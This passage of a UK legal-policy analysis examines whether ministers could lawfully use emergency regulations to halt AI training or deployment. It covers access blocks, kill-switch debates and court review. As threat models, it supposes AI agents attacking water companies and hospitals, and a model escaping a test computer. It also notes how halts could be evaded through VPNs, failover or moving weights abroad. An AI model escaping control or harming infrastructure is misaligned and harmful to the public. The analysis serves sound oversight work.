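Ministers could enforce an order more easily against a company with data centres or bank accounts in Britain, because officers can enter a building and a court can seize money. Without such assets, a penalty is hard to collect, even when Parliament clearly meant the law to apply overseas. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act in October 2025. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

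Large AI companies have more to lose than 4chan. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the European Union, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy almost at once and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The Italian regulator had a law that expressly covered foreign companies, but OpenAI presumably complied mainly to keep its European customers.

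The episode also showed that a developer can withdraw a service from one country if it wants to. Companies already treat Britain separately when they launch products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

### Where the models are

The UK is very strong in AI research but has "little in the way of native frontier development" (development of the most capable models at any given time), according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. Smith writes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

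Computing power is just as unevenly distributed. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, the United States had about three quarters and China about 15%, which left roughly a tenth for all other countries combined.

Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, was Britain's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in July 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site that summer, some 37 times as many. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a supercomputer with more than 23,000 chips at Loughton in Essex. By early 2026 ministers had designated five "AI growth zones" and promised data centres there quicker planning decisions and grid connections. The zones are at Culham in Oxfordshire and in the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales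 and Lanarkshire.

In 2025 the Government forecast that the UK would need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. Meta said the same year that a single campus it was building in Louisiana could grow to 5 gigawatts. Most of these figures are more than a year old and capacity will have grown since, but the UK's share has probably not changed much.

A dangerous training run could take place in Britain, but most of the risk lies elsewhere. A UK training halt would leave nearly all of the world's largest training runs unaffected.

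Britain has too few chips to matter much in training, but easily enough to host an attack, because running a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it. American companies already run some of their models in British data centres, often for customers that want their data kept in the country. Attackers can rent machines in Britain too.

### Blocking a foreign model

In the foreign-model case, ministers would first ask the American company to close the accounts behind the harm. This is quick, needs no regulations, and would often work. If the company refuses, or cannot tell the attackers from its other customers, the remaining option is an access block.

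| Who gets the order | What they could do | Easiest way round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet providers | Refuse to connect customers to the service | A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country |
| App stores | Remove the app from their UK stores | The service's website, or an app already on the phone |
| Cloud companies that resell the model | Cut off customers in the UK | An account registered abroad |
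| Businesses in the UK | Stop using the model | Buying a foreign product with the model hidden inside |

One way internet providers can block a service is to refuse to supply the number a user's computer needs to find it, known as its IP address. Users can get past this by changing one setting so that another company supplies the number. Another way is to drop all traffic to that number, but unrelated websites often share one. In Spain in 2025, providers trying to block pirated football streams also cut off many innocent sites that used the same content delivery company, Cloudflare.

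People can get around both methods with a VPN. When the Online Safety Act's age checks began in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's UK download chart within days. The people avoiding those checks were ordinary members of the public, and someone planning an attack on a water company would be at least as determined.

Cloud companies are a better target than internet providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell models to businesses, know where those customers are, and have staff and data centres in the UK. Their customers are mostly law-abiding firms that would not use a false foreign account to evade an emergency ban. But this means a block would be effective only against the people least likely to be causing the harm. A block may also hurt cyber defenders. Smith points out that engineers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind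 an estimated 70% of websites.

The bigger weakness of an access block is that it works only on users in the UK. Attackers in another country can connect to the American model from there and then attack the British water company from their own computers, so no British provider carries the traffic between them and the model. Attackers also don't need much money or equipment. According to a National Cyber Security Centre report of March 2026, cited by the University of Surrey, the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt.

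Blocking would help against attackers abroad in one situation. If the model's agents were connecting to British systems directly from the American company's servers, providers could filter out traffic from those servers. Regulations could certainly order this, though it is more a defence of British networks than an access block. The agents might then route their traffic through other machines, but doing so would at least slow them down.

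Open-weight models are harder still to restrict, because anyone can download the published weights and run them without contacting the developer again, so there is no service to block. Regulations could ban British data centres from running a named open-weight model and order websites to stop offering it to people in the UK. But they could not remove it from computers abroad or from a private server whose owner has not disclosed it, and even the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

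Blocking people's access to a service that many use for lawful purposes also raises questions about free expression, which depend on Convention rights.

### The objection that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off"

The Government made the territorial argument itself in September 2026, when it opposed proposals to add a last-resort shutdown power to the Cyber Bill. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, Press Association).

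Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised with Parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian magazine report, he thought one country could not make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. He thought it would be mostly ineffective because it would turn off only the AI in British data centres. The headline of Hale's (2026) TechRadar report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, carried a related warning that stopping AI at home would not protect Britain from superintelligence built in the US.

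Supporters of the power mostly accept that it would reach only the UK. ControlAI's campaigners, who worked on Alex Sobel's proposed amendment, explain in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it covers data centres in the UK. Sobel called the threat "an international security problem demanding an international solution" in a PoliticsHome article about a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. He conceded that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but thought it would force the government to confront the danger.

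Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer behind a similar amendment, had the narrower aim of creating a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power was necessary but solved only half the problem, because dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over Britain.

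The Cabinet Office's objection is right about AI in general, but it does not address Clement-Jones's point, because stopping one group of agents in one building does not require turning off all AI. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an analysis by the trade publication A-Team Insight, concedes that an emergency shutdown could work against a system concentrated in the UK, including a training run.

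A UK order is less likely to stop a system spread over several countries. Companies design important services to survive the loss of a data centre, so when one goes down, traffic moves automatically to another, perhaps in Ireland or the Netherlands. Agents' passwords and queued tasks may also keep working after the model stops. In the attack case, ministers would therefore need to order the operator to disconnect machines, cancel passwords and freeze queued tasks. They would also need to ask foreign governments to act against copies elsewhere.

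Officials would first have to find out where the agents were running. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the Government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. If that team could quickly establish whether an attack was being run from the UK or from abroad, ministers would know whether a UK order was worth making.

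### The American shutdown of June 2026

A government can restrict access to AI models abroad when the developer is within its jurisdiction, as the United States did in June 2026. A new US Department of Commerce rule required Anthropic to have a licence to give foreigners access to its two most capable models, whichever country those users were in. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* identifies the models as Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in Britain lost access without warning and did not get it back until the US lifted the controls on 1 July.

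A single order to one company cut off access more completely than any British access block could. VPNs could not get around it because there was no longer a working service to connect to. The rule depended on who users were as well as where they were, which probably explains why Anthropic could not just block foreign internet addresses, as OpenAI had done with Italian ones.

The US Congress may make this sort of action easier. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Lieu), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model and would require developers to keep the technical ability to do so.

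If the model is foreign, then, a British minister's most useful step might be to telephone the US government. It has the power to act, but it would decide for its own reasons. In June it acted against foreign users, and it could as easily decline to shut down a profitable American model to protect a British water company. Britain would have no legal means of changing that decision. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but this principle has not yet been turned into a procedure for emergencies.

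The Surrey white paper recommends that Britain negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access, and run foreign frontier models on machines in the UK so that nobody can cut them off from abroad. Both measures are meant to keep AI available, but they could also help Britain to halt it. An agreement between governments could include a promise to act on an ally's request in an emergency, and a British order could stop more foreign models if more of them ran in British data centres.

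### When a measure is not "appropriate"

These limits affect whether an order would be lawful as well as what it would achieve. Emergency regulations may contain only "appropriate" provisions, and it is hard to call a measure appropriate if it cannot affect the danger.

To pass the test, a provision need only mitigate one aspect of the emergency, so an access block that some users evade could pass if some of the people doing the harm were in the UK. Filtering hostile traffic from American servers would pass easily. Regulations requiring an American company to stop supplying UK users might also pass, even if Britain could not enforce them, because the company might well comply, as OpenAI did in Italy.

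A ban on UK access would probably fail if ministers knew that every attacker was abroad, because it would deny the model to British hospitals, banks and security teams but not to their attackers. Ministers might argue that they could not be sure where the attackers were, which would be reasonable on the first day but unconvincing two weeks later.

Halting a single training run in Britain is easier to defend. The company could start again overseas, but moving would take time, and an order to keep the weights in the building would slow the move further. If the company already had a copy of the model on a large cluster in Texas, the halt might delay it by only a few hours, and ministers would have to explain what the regulations were achieving.

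It would be much harder to use Part 2 to ban all large-scale training in Britain on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten the country. Even if that threat counted as an emergency, nearly all of the training causing it would continue abroad. Sobel argues that Britain should act first and persuade others to follow. That is a reasonable case for an Act of Parliament but a weak basis for emergency regulations, because ministers would be relying on persuading other governments within 30 days.

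## Proportionality, human rights and the courts

Ministers must keep the effect of emergency regulations in proportion to the danger and respect Convention rights. A court can quash regulations that fail either test, even if they would effectively halt AI training or deployment. Regulations that stopped one dangerous system on good evidence would probably survive a challenge, but a ban on all large-scale training probably would not, because ministers would struggle to explain why a less restrictive measure would not be enough.

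### What ministers declare and what judges decide

Section 20(5) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires whoever makes emergency regulations to declare that the regulations are proportionate and respect Convention rights. Section 23(1) also applies the proportionality test to each provision separately.

The declaration about rights was added late. Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat who wanted a tighter definition of emergency, secured a commitment to it in committee, and Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister, confirmed the commitment in a written answer in March 2004 (Hansard, 2004).

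A court treats the two declarations differently. On proportionality under the Act, it asks whether the minister was genuinely and reasonably satisfied. On Convention rights, judges decide for themselves, because the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a minister to breach those rights, whatever the minister believed. In a 2006 case about school uniform, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the outcome matters, not the quality of the reasoning behind it. A minister might therefore win without having considered free expression, or lose after considering it carefully, though judges give more weight to a carefully reasoned view.

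Ministers cannot avoid this by amending the Human Rights Act, because section 23(5) forbids it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still worried in 2004 that the very wide wording of what became section 22(3) might let ministers release public authorities from their duties. A lawyer could argue that regulations may "disapply" the Human Rights Act without amending it, since section 22(3)(j) mentions disapplying a law separately from modifying it. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, because it would make section 23(5) pointless.

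### The 2003 plan to stop courts quashing regulations

Under the Human Rights Act, a court can quash subordinate legislation that breaches Convention rights, but it can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with them, which leaves the Act in force until ministers or Parliament change it. Clause 25 of the draft Bill of June 2003 would have treated emergency regulations as Acts for this purpose, so people would still have had to obey a regulation after a court found that it breached their rights.

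Lord Lester of Herne Hill, a human rights barrister, asked whether this had any precedent. Lord Williams of Mostyn replied for the Government that emergency regulations were "a unique case" (Hansard, 2003). He said courts could still strike them down on other grounds, such as ministers exceeding their powers, and block action that officials took under them. The joint committee examining the draft was not reassured, and recommended that the Bill expressly prohibit regulations that contravened "inalienable rights" under the European Convention (quoted in Statewatch, *UK*, 2003).

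The Government dropped the clause, then found that this was not enough because the Human Rights Act itself treats some regulations as primary legislation, particularly those that amend an Act. Part of the clause's protection for emergency regulations would therefore have remained by accident. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2004) records Alexander moving the amendment that became section 30(2), which makes emergency regulations always count as subordinate legislation for human rights purposes. He said the Government had included the original clause "to prompt discussion", and Allan replied that it had also prompted "horrified responses".

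Section 30(2) matters for AI because regulations imposing a useful halt might well change an Act. For example, regulations that let government technicians remove AI agents from other people's computers would modify the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Without section 30(2), a court might have been unable to quash those regulations for breaching Convention rights.

A court can often quash one provision of the emergency regulations and leave the rest in force. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have also been able to delay when a quashing order takes effect, which would give ministers a few days to write narrower regulations while a dangerous system stayed off.

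### The order against Bank Mellat

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. It used the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which, like Part 2, required the measure to be proportionate and to have Parliament's approval. The bank had served two organisations involved in the programme, but did not know what they were doing and had conscientiously followed procedures meant to avoid such customers, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2013).

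By five votes to four, the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) set the direction aside. The case is also the source of the test that British courts now use for proportionality. Lord Reed, who formulated it, was in the minority on the result, but the majority did not disagree with his formulation, as vLex's *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, a later judgment, points out. He drew on a Canadian case from 1986. Greene (2021), in *Closing places of worship and COVID-19*, sets out the four questions:

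1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could ministers have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure's contribution to the aim outweigh its effect on the people it restricts?

The Treasury lost mainly because the majority thought it arbitrary to single out Bank Mellat for a risk inherent in banking that comparable banks also posed. The majority also objected that the Treasury's argument in court was not the one ministers had put to Parliament. The minority thought that the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgement and had good reasons for not acting against every Iranian bank.

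The UK Supreme Court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its side first. Fairness requires this when an order targets a particular person, unless the statute excludes it, or a warning would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. Parliament's later approval of the order made no difference. There would be no time for a hearing in the attack case, but in the training case ministers should normally give the company one, even if only a two-hour video call, and ask it to pause in the meantime. They could skip the hearing if they had reason to think the company would use the time to copy the weights abroad.

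The bank later sued for more than £1 billion in damages, and the Treasury settled the claim in 2019.

### One system, one company or everybody

The table applies the four questions to the halt in the attack case, a halt to one company's training run, and a ban on all large-scale training in Britain.

| | Agents at one site | One training run | All large-scale training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Saving lives now | Preventing an escape | Preventing a future catastrophe |
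| Connection | Direct | Good, if tests on this model revealed the danger | Weak, as most such training happens abroad |
| Milder options | Disconnect only the affected machines | Isolate the computers; allow supervised tests | Compulsory reporting; inspections; halting only runs that fail a test |
| Who else it harms | Other customers in the building | Mainly the company | Every developer, including those nobody fears |

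Bank Mellat's case shows that a narrow order can still be unlawful. Suppose ministers halted one company's training because their scientists think all models of that size are dangerous, while another company was training a similar model behind similar security. The halted company could make nearly the same argument as the bank. Ministers would have a good answer if they had acted because a saved copy of this particular model had broken out of a test computer. Evidence about the particular model therefore helps to show both that an emergency exists and that the choice of target is not arbitrary.

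No company could complain that a blanket ban singled it out, but the government would find it very hard to show that a milder measure would not have worked. Its best defence would be that nobody yet knows which run is dangerous. If a model had just escaped and officials could not tell whose security flaw had allowed it, a three- or four-day freeze on every large run while inspectors checked each site might well be proportionate. Britain has few enough of these runs for that to be practical. A month-long ban that gave companies no way to show their own runs were safe would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

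### Property and compensation

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, and companies can rely on it. Possessions include intellectual property, so model weights very probably count, whatever "property" means in the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Future profits generally don't count, so a developer could not claim for losing its lead over a competitor.

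The European Court of Human Rights has held that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. A state that only controls how owners use their property has much more freedom, and often need not pay at all.

A 30-day halt to training is a control of the use of property, since the company keeps its computers, its staff and the saved model. The lockdown regulations that the businessman Simon Dolan challenged in 2020 were also a control of use. For this reason, the Court of Appeal in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (2020) described the Government's margin of judgement over property as "particularly wide". The court also took account of the financial support that ministers had given businesses, which an AI company might not get.

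A company renting 10,000 chips at £2 an hour each would spend £14.4 million on them over 30 days, although it could use some of them for other work.

Restricting how someone uses their property can require the state to compensate them. Mr Mott held an old right to trap fish in the Severn estuary and caught about 600 salmon a year. To protect the fish, the Environment Agency limited him to 30 a year and then to fewer. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Agency should have compensated him, because the limits had left him with almost nothing and he bore most of the burden. An AI developer that ministers halted for a month could not make the same argument. Its case would start to resemble Mr Mott's if they halted it month after month and left its competitors alone.

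Ordering a company to delete its model would be a taking, or something very close to it. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the advancing Japanese army, and in 1964 the House of Lords held that the Crown had to pay compensation. Parliament then passed an Act cancelling the debt retrospectively. Section 22(3)(c) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows destruction "with or without compensation", so that Act would not itself require ministers to pay, but the Convention usually would. Compensation might not be due for a model so dangerous that nobody could lawfully run it, since its market value might be close to nothing.

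### Free expression and blocked websites

Blocking access interferes with Article 10 of the Convention, which protects the freedom to receive information as well as to publish it. The nearest precedents are two Strasbourg cases against Turkey.

Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, kept his academic work on a website hosted by Google Sites. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on someone else's Google Sites page, which prosecutors said insulted the memory of Atatürk. The telecoms authority said this was technically possible only by blocking all of Google Sites. The court ordered that, and Yıldırım lost access to his own site. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 10 because Turkish law had no strict framework for such blocks and the judges had not considered a narrower measure or the effect on other users.

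In *Cengiz and Others v Turkey* (2015), three law academics complained that Turkey had blocked YouTube from 2008 to 2010 over about ten videos. They were ordinary users and nobody had accused them of anything, but the Strasbourg court accepted that the block had affected their rights because they used YouTube in their work and had no equivalent platform. The court found a breach because Turkish law at the time did not authorise blocking a whole website.

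Emergency regulations could easily avoid the problem in *Cengiz* by stating exactly what officials may block, but the problem in *Yıldırım* is harder. If a few hundred people were using a model to attack water companies while several million used it to write letters and code, ministers would have to show that they had considered the other users. If closing the attackers' accounts did not work, they should consider blocking only the model's ability to act as an agent before blocking the whole service.

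Some users might not have a case. In 2014 the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint about two blocked music-streaming sites because the applicant could find music elsewhere. If several rival chatbots remained available, a court might reject a user's complaint about losing one for the same reason. That reasoning would be weaker against a business that had built its products around the blocked model.

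### The duty to protect life

Human rights law can also require ministers to act. Under Article 2 of the Convention, a state must take reasonable steps to protect people from a real and immediate risk to life that it knows or ought to know about. It must also regulate dangerous activities.

The most instructive case is a 2004 judgment in which the Strasbourg court held that Turkey had breached the right to life by failing to act on a known danger at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. An expert report had warned in 1991 that methane building up in the tip could explode, but the authorities argued about who should deal with it and did nothing effective. In April 1993 the tip exploded and 39 people died in the shanty town below. If government scientists had watched a model break out of a test computer, and ministers ignored the warning and people died, bereaved families would rely on this case.

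A claimant is much less likely to succeed in using Article 2 to force ministers to halt a training run beforehand. Judges give governments wide discretion over how to protect life, and the danger from a half-trained model is more disputed than the danger from methane. A campaign group would also struggle to bring the claim. As the Court of Appeal explained in Dolan, only a "victim" of a breach can sue under the Human Rights Act, whereas a claimant in ordinary judicial review needs only a sufficient interest.

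The duty is more useful to ministers as a defence. When a company says a halt interferes with its property, ministers can answer that they were protecting other people's right to life. Greene, a law lecturer, criticises judges for leaving this argument out. He thinks public debate during the pandemic treated rights mainly as freedom from state interference and neglected the state's duty to patients and people at risk.

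### The harm a shutdown could do

A shutdown can also lead to deaths. In June 2024 a criminal cyberattack disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack affected a single supplier serving part of London, and the hospitals had no warning.

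Medicine already relies on AI for some urgent decisions. By 2025 every specialist stroke centre in England was using software that reads brain scans. Brain tissue dies quickly during a stroke, and an early analysis found that such software had cut the average time between a patient's arrival and treatment from 140 minutes to 79. These tools usually run on small specialised models, so a halt that named one large commercial model would not affect them, but a halt to "AI systems" would. Hospitals would then go back to waiting for a specialist to read each scan.

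In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they used AI, and about a third of the uses they reported came from outside suppliers. The share of firms using AI will have grown since. A bank that lost its fraud-screening software would have to choose between stopping payments and letting fraudulent ones through. Most other businesses would lose money and time, which matters when assessing proportionality but weighs less than lives.

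Ministers would therefore need to know who depends on a system before they switch it off. In the attack case, the agents are already disabling hospitals, so a shutdown that takes a few more hospital computers offline for six hours could easily be justified. A shutdown would be harder to justify if the data centre also ran a region's ambulance dispatch system and nobody had checked. The outline regulations require a warning to essential users, which gives hospitals time to switch to paper or a backup. In the training case, almost nobody depends on the model yet, so a halt would mainly harm the company and would disrupt the public less than one after deployment.

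An access block lies somewhere in between. Britain briefly experienced one in June 2026, when the American licensing rule cut off Anthropic's two best models without warning. Companies with a second supplier could switch, and a court would probably ask how many British users had one.

### How closely judges would look

Part 2 repeatedly requires that the person making the regulations "is satisfied" of something, and a minister's sincere belief is not enough to meet that requirement. In 1976 the Education Secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools, under a statute that applied if he was "satisfied" that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against him, holding that judges could check whether the facts he needed for his view existed and whether he had taken them properly into account. A minister who halted a model on the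 basis of a newspaper story, without asking the AI Security Institute, would lose for the same reason.

Judges tend to defer more on whether there is an emergency than on what ministers do about it. The leading example is the Belmarsh case, which the House of Lords decided in December 2004, less than a month after the Act received Royal Assent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had let ministers detain without trial foreign terrorism suspects who could not be deported. *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a later ruling by the European Court of Human Rights in the same dispute, describes the Lords' judgment in detail.

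By eight to one, the Lords refused to overturn the finding that there was a public emergency. Lord Hope, one of the eight, reasoned that the threat of attacks was itself the emergency, even though no attack was yet imminent, and that attacks might come without warning. His reasoning is close to the wide reading of section 21(2), on which a dangerous situation is itself an emergency. It gives ministers useful support in the training case but is not conclusive, because Lord Hope was interpreting the Convention and not the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, and because al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people.

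The Lords were far stricter about the detentions. They rejected the Government's argument that the response to the threat was a matter for ministers and Parliament alone, and a majority found the scheme disproportionate. It did not cover British suspects, who were also dangerous, and it let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, as two had done. Lord Bingham found it hard to reconcile this with a belief that they could do serious harm. An AI company could make a similar argument if ministers called its model a grave threat to the country but let the company move the weights to Ireland and continue its work there.

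The case also shows the effect of section 30(2). The Lords could only declare the detention power incompatible with the Convention, because it was in an Act, but they quashed the order that supported it (LCCSA, *A (FC) & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2004, a solicitors' association's note on the case). Courts could quash emergency regulations in the same way.

### Two pandemic cases with different results

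Dolan's challenge to the first lockdown failed. The Court of Appeal said that courts should be slow to interfere with decisions that depend on complex scientific evidence, if ministers have consulted their experts. The court said it was "neither here nor there" that other scientists disagreed. It gave weight to Parliament's approval of the regulations and noted that knowledge of the virus was still developing. It also thought the regulations were hard to call incompatible with freedom of assembly in every case, because they made an exception for anyone with a "reasonable excuse".

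The principle about scientific evidence comes from a challenge to an emergency ban on cheese. In 1998 a boy fell seriously ill with E. coli after eating Caerphilly made by Duckett's, a small Somerset firm, and the Health Secretary banned all the firm's cheese. A wholesaler argued that the ban went too far, and won in the High Court but lost on appeal. The ban is a fairly close parallel to a training halt because it was an emergency measure that covered everything one producer made and relied on an official's reading of disputed science.

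Dolan's lawyers also argued that ministers should have used the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. The Court of Appeal called it an Act "of last resort". It thought that Covid-19 appeared to meet section 19 and that ministers could have used Part 2 but did not have to. The court had not heard detailed argument on this, so its view carries limited weight.

In March 2021, the Court of Session in Edinburgh reached a different result in a case brought by the Reverend William Philip and 26 other church leaders. Scottish ministers had closed all places of worship to slow a new variant of the virus. Lord Braid accepted that their aim was important and the closures rational, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *Success of churches in Court of Session action* (2021). He ruled the closures unlawful because ministers had not shown that milder measures were unavailable. Their own advisers had said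 that a limit of 20 worshippers should suffice, and ministers gave no good reason for rejecting a lower limit or for banning private prayer. He also found that the data did not justify their claim that 800,000 people in Scotland regularly attended church.

Lord Braid made clear that he had decided only that the regulations "went further than they were lawfully able to do", not that it was safe for churches to open (quoted in Cranmer, *COVID-19*). *Hercules comes to Scotland*, an academic commentary, describes the case as probably the first successful challenge to lockdown regulations. Greene approves of Lord Braid's close scrutiny but thinks he should have given more weight to the rights of people whom the virus might kill.

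The two cases differ partly because of timing. Dolan challenged measures from the first weeks of a new disease, when ministers had little evidence. The measures before Lord Braid dated from January 2021, when ministers had nine months of experience and specific advice, which they had not followed. In an AI emergency, judges would probably defer to ministers for the first few days, as in Dolan's case, and scrutinise them more closely by the third or fourth week, as Lord Braid did. A company's lawyers would look first for a memo in which government scientists said that isolating the computers would be enough.

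How far judges defer to the government also depends on who knows more. Greene argues that a government must show its evidence to earn deference. Ministers in a pandemic could call on epidemiologists with no commercial stake, whereas the people who best understand a half-trained model usually work for the company training it. The AI Security Institute would be a credible witness, but its staff may have had access to the model for only a few days. However, judges know that the company has an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

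### Getting to court in time

Section 22(5) requires anyone making emergency regulations to consider the importance of ensuring that the High Court and the Court of Session can hear challenges to them and that Parliament can debate them, but it does not guarantee either. In the Lords, one peer had proposed going further, with a duty to protect public access to justice and an independent judiciary, except in the first 30 days if time was short (Hansard, 2004).

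In an AI emergency, fairly ordinary practical problems could limit access to the courts. Regulations that ban a company from discussing a model should exempt discussions with its lawyers and expert witnesses. Regulations that seal the model should let those experts inspect it under supervision, or the company cannot test the government's evidence. The attack or the shutdown might also disable the courts' own computers.

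Anyone challenging a halt would have to act quickly. Claims for judicial review must reach the court promptly, and the Court of Appeal doubted that Dolan had been prompt enough in taking almost two months. Emergency regulations last 30 days at most, after which a challenge may become "academic", meaning that its outcome would have no practical effect. Courts usually decline to hear academic claims that depend on their particular facts, as most arguments about proportionality do. A company's claim for damages would stay live for longer. An engineer prosecuted for disobeying an order could also challenge the regulations later, because a criminal defendant can argue that they were never valid.

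Courts can work quickly when they need to. In 2019, less than four weeks after the Prime Minister advised the Queen to suspend Parliament, the Supreme Court ruled that the suspension was unlawful. Two lower courts had already heard the arguments by then.

A company might ask for interim relief, a temporary order suspending the halt until a full hearing, but it would probably fail. Judges are reluctant to suspend legislation that looks valid unless the challenge is especially strong, and they compare the harm each mistake would cause. Wrongly allowing training to continue could let an AI escape, which nobody could undo, while wrongly keeping the halt would lose the company a few weeks and some money. A hospital asking for an exemption would have a much better chance, because it could argue that the halt would harm patients.

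Judges often require anyone seeking an injunction to promise to pay for any loss it causes if they later lose the case. According to TheyWorkForYou's transcript, Oliver Heald, a Conservative, asked in 2004 whether this would apply under Part 2, and Alexander replied that remedies were a matter for the courts. Few companies could make a meaningful promise to pay for the damage from an escaped model.

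### Secret evidence

Ministers might not want to explain in public how they know that a model is dangerous. The evidence could include intelligence about an attacker, or details of a model's escape that would help someone repeat it. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can hear such evidence in a closed session, without the company or its lawyers, if disclosure would damage national security. A security-cleared lawyer, the special advocate, argues for the company there but normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with it.

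In Bank Mellat's case, under an earlier statute, the High Court judge heard some of the Treasury's evidence in secret and wrote a closed judgment about it. UKSCBlog's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (Nos 1 and 2)* notes that the secret evidence was not said to have decided proportionality. The Treasury still had to disclose enough for the bank to answer the main allegations. An AI company would be entitled to argue for the same disclosure, and could often reply in detail because it has the model and the logs. Secrecy would hurt it most if the evidence came from an informer on its staff.

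### Derogating from the Convention

Article 15 lets a state derogate from (suspend) some of its Convention duties in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". According to a factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights, the measures must be strictly required by the situation and consistent with the state's other international obligations. A state cannot suspend the ban on torture, and it can suspend the right to life only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

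The threshold for derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights is higher than the one in section 19 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. An emergency in a single English region can meet the section 19 test but would rarely threaten the life of the nation. In the Belmarsh case, Lord Hoffmann denied that even terrorism did so, writing that the real threat came "from laws such as these". According to Greene, the UK was not among the ten states that derogated during the pandemic.

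Ministers would seldom need to derogate to halt AI. The rights to property and free expression already allow proportionate limits, and a derogation would not remove the need to show that each measure was strictly required. A derogation might matter if ministers wanted to detain people, such as engineers they suspected of helping a model to escape, because the right to liberty has only a short list of exceptions. Greene thinks that if restrictions last more than about two months, it may be better to derogate openly than to stretch the ordinary meaning of rights and leave a precedent for calmer times. The order that gives a derogation effect in UK law lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it, and the courts can quash it, as they did in the Belmarsh case.

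## Making, approving and renewing the regulations

Ministers could bring regulations halting an AI system into force within hours, before any MP or peer had seen them. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of a minister formally presenting them, and even approved regulations end after 30 days. That is probably long enough to stop an attack, but a training run could stay dangerous for months, so ministers would have to repeat the whole procedure each time the 30 days ran out.

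### Who signs the regulations

The King approves an Order in Council at a meeting of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians who formally advise the monarch. Only a few ministers attend. The Council usually meets about once a month, but ministers can arrange a meeting at short notice, and during the pandemic it met by video. The monarch does not have to be in the country. In February 1974 the Queen was abroad, and Hansard (1974) records that the Queen Mother and Princess Margaret proclaimed a state of emergency on her behalf.

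A senior minister may sign instead if arranging an Order would cause "serious delay", which section 20(4) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines as a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or limit it. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's short guide, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, describes the minister as a fallback for the unlikely event that the monarch cannot act, but the definition is wider. If AI agents were shutting down one hospital after another, for example, waiting an extra hour for an Order might cause serious damage.

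But the delay has to come from arranging the Order, not from writing the regulations. In the attack case, officials would need several hours to draft them whoever signed, and could set up a video meeting with the King in that time. A minister could justify signing alone if the attack had cut communications with the palace. Otherwise an Order in Council is safer, because a company would have one fewer decision to challenge.

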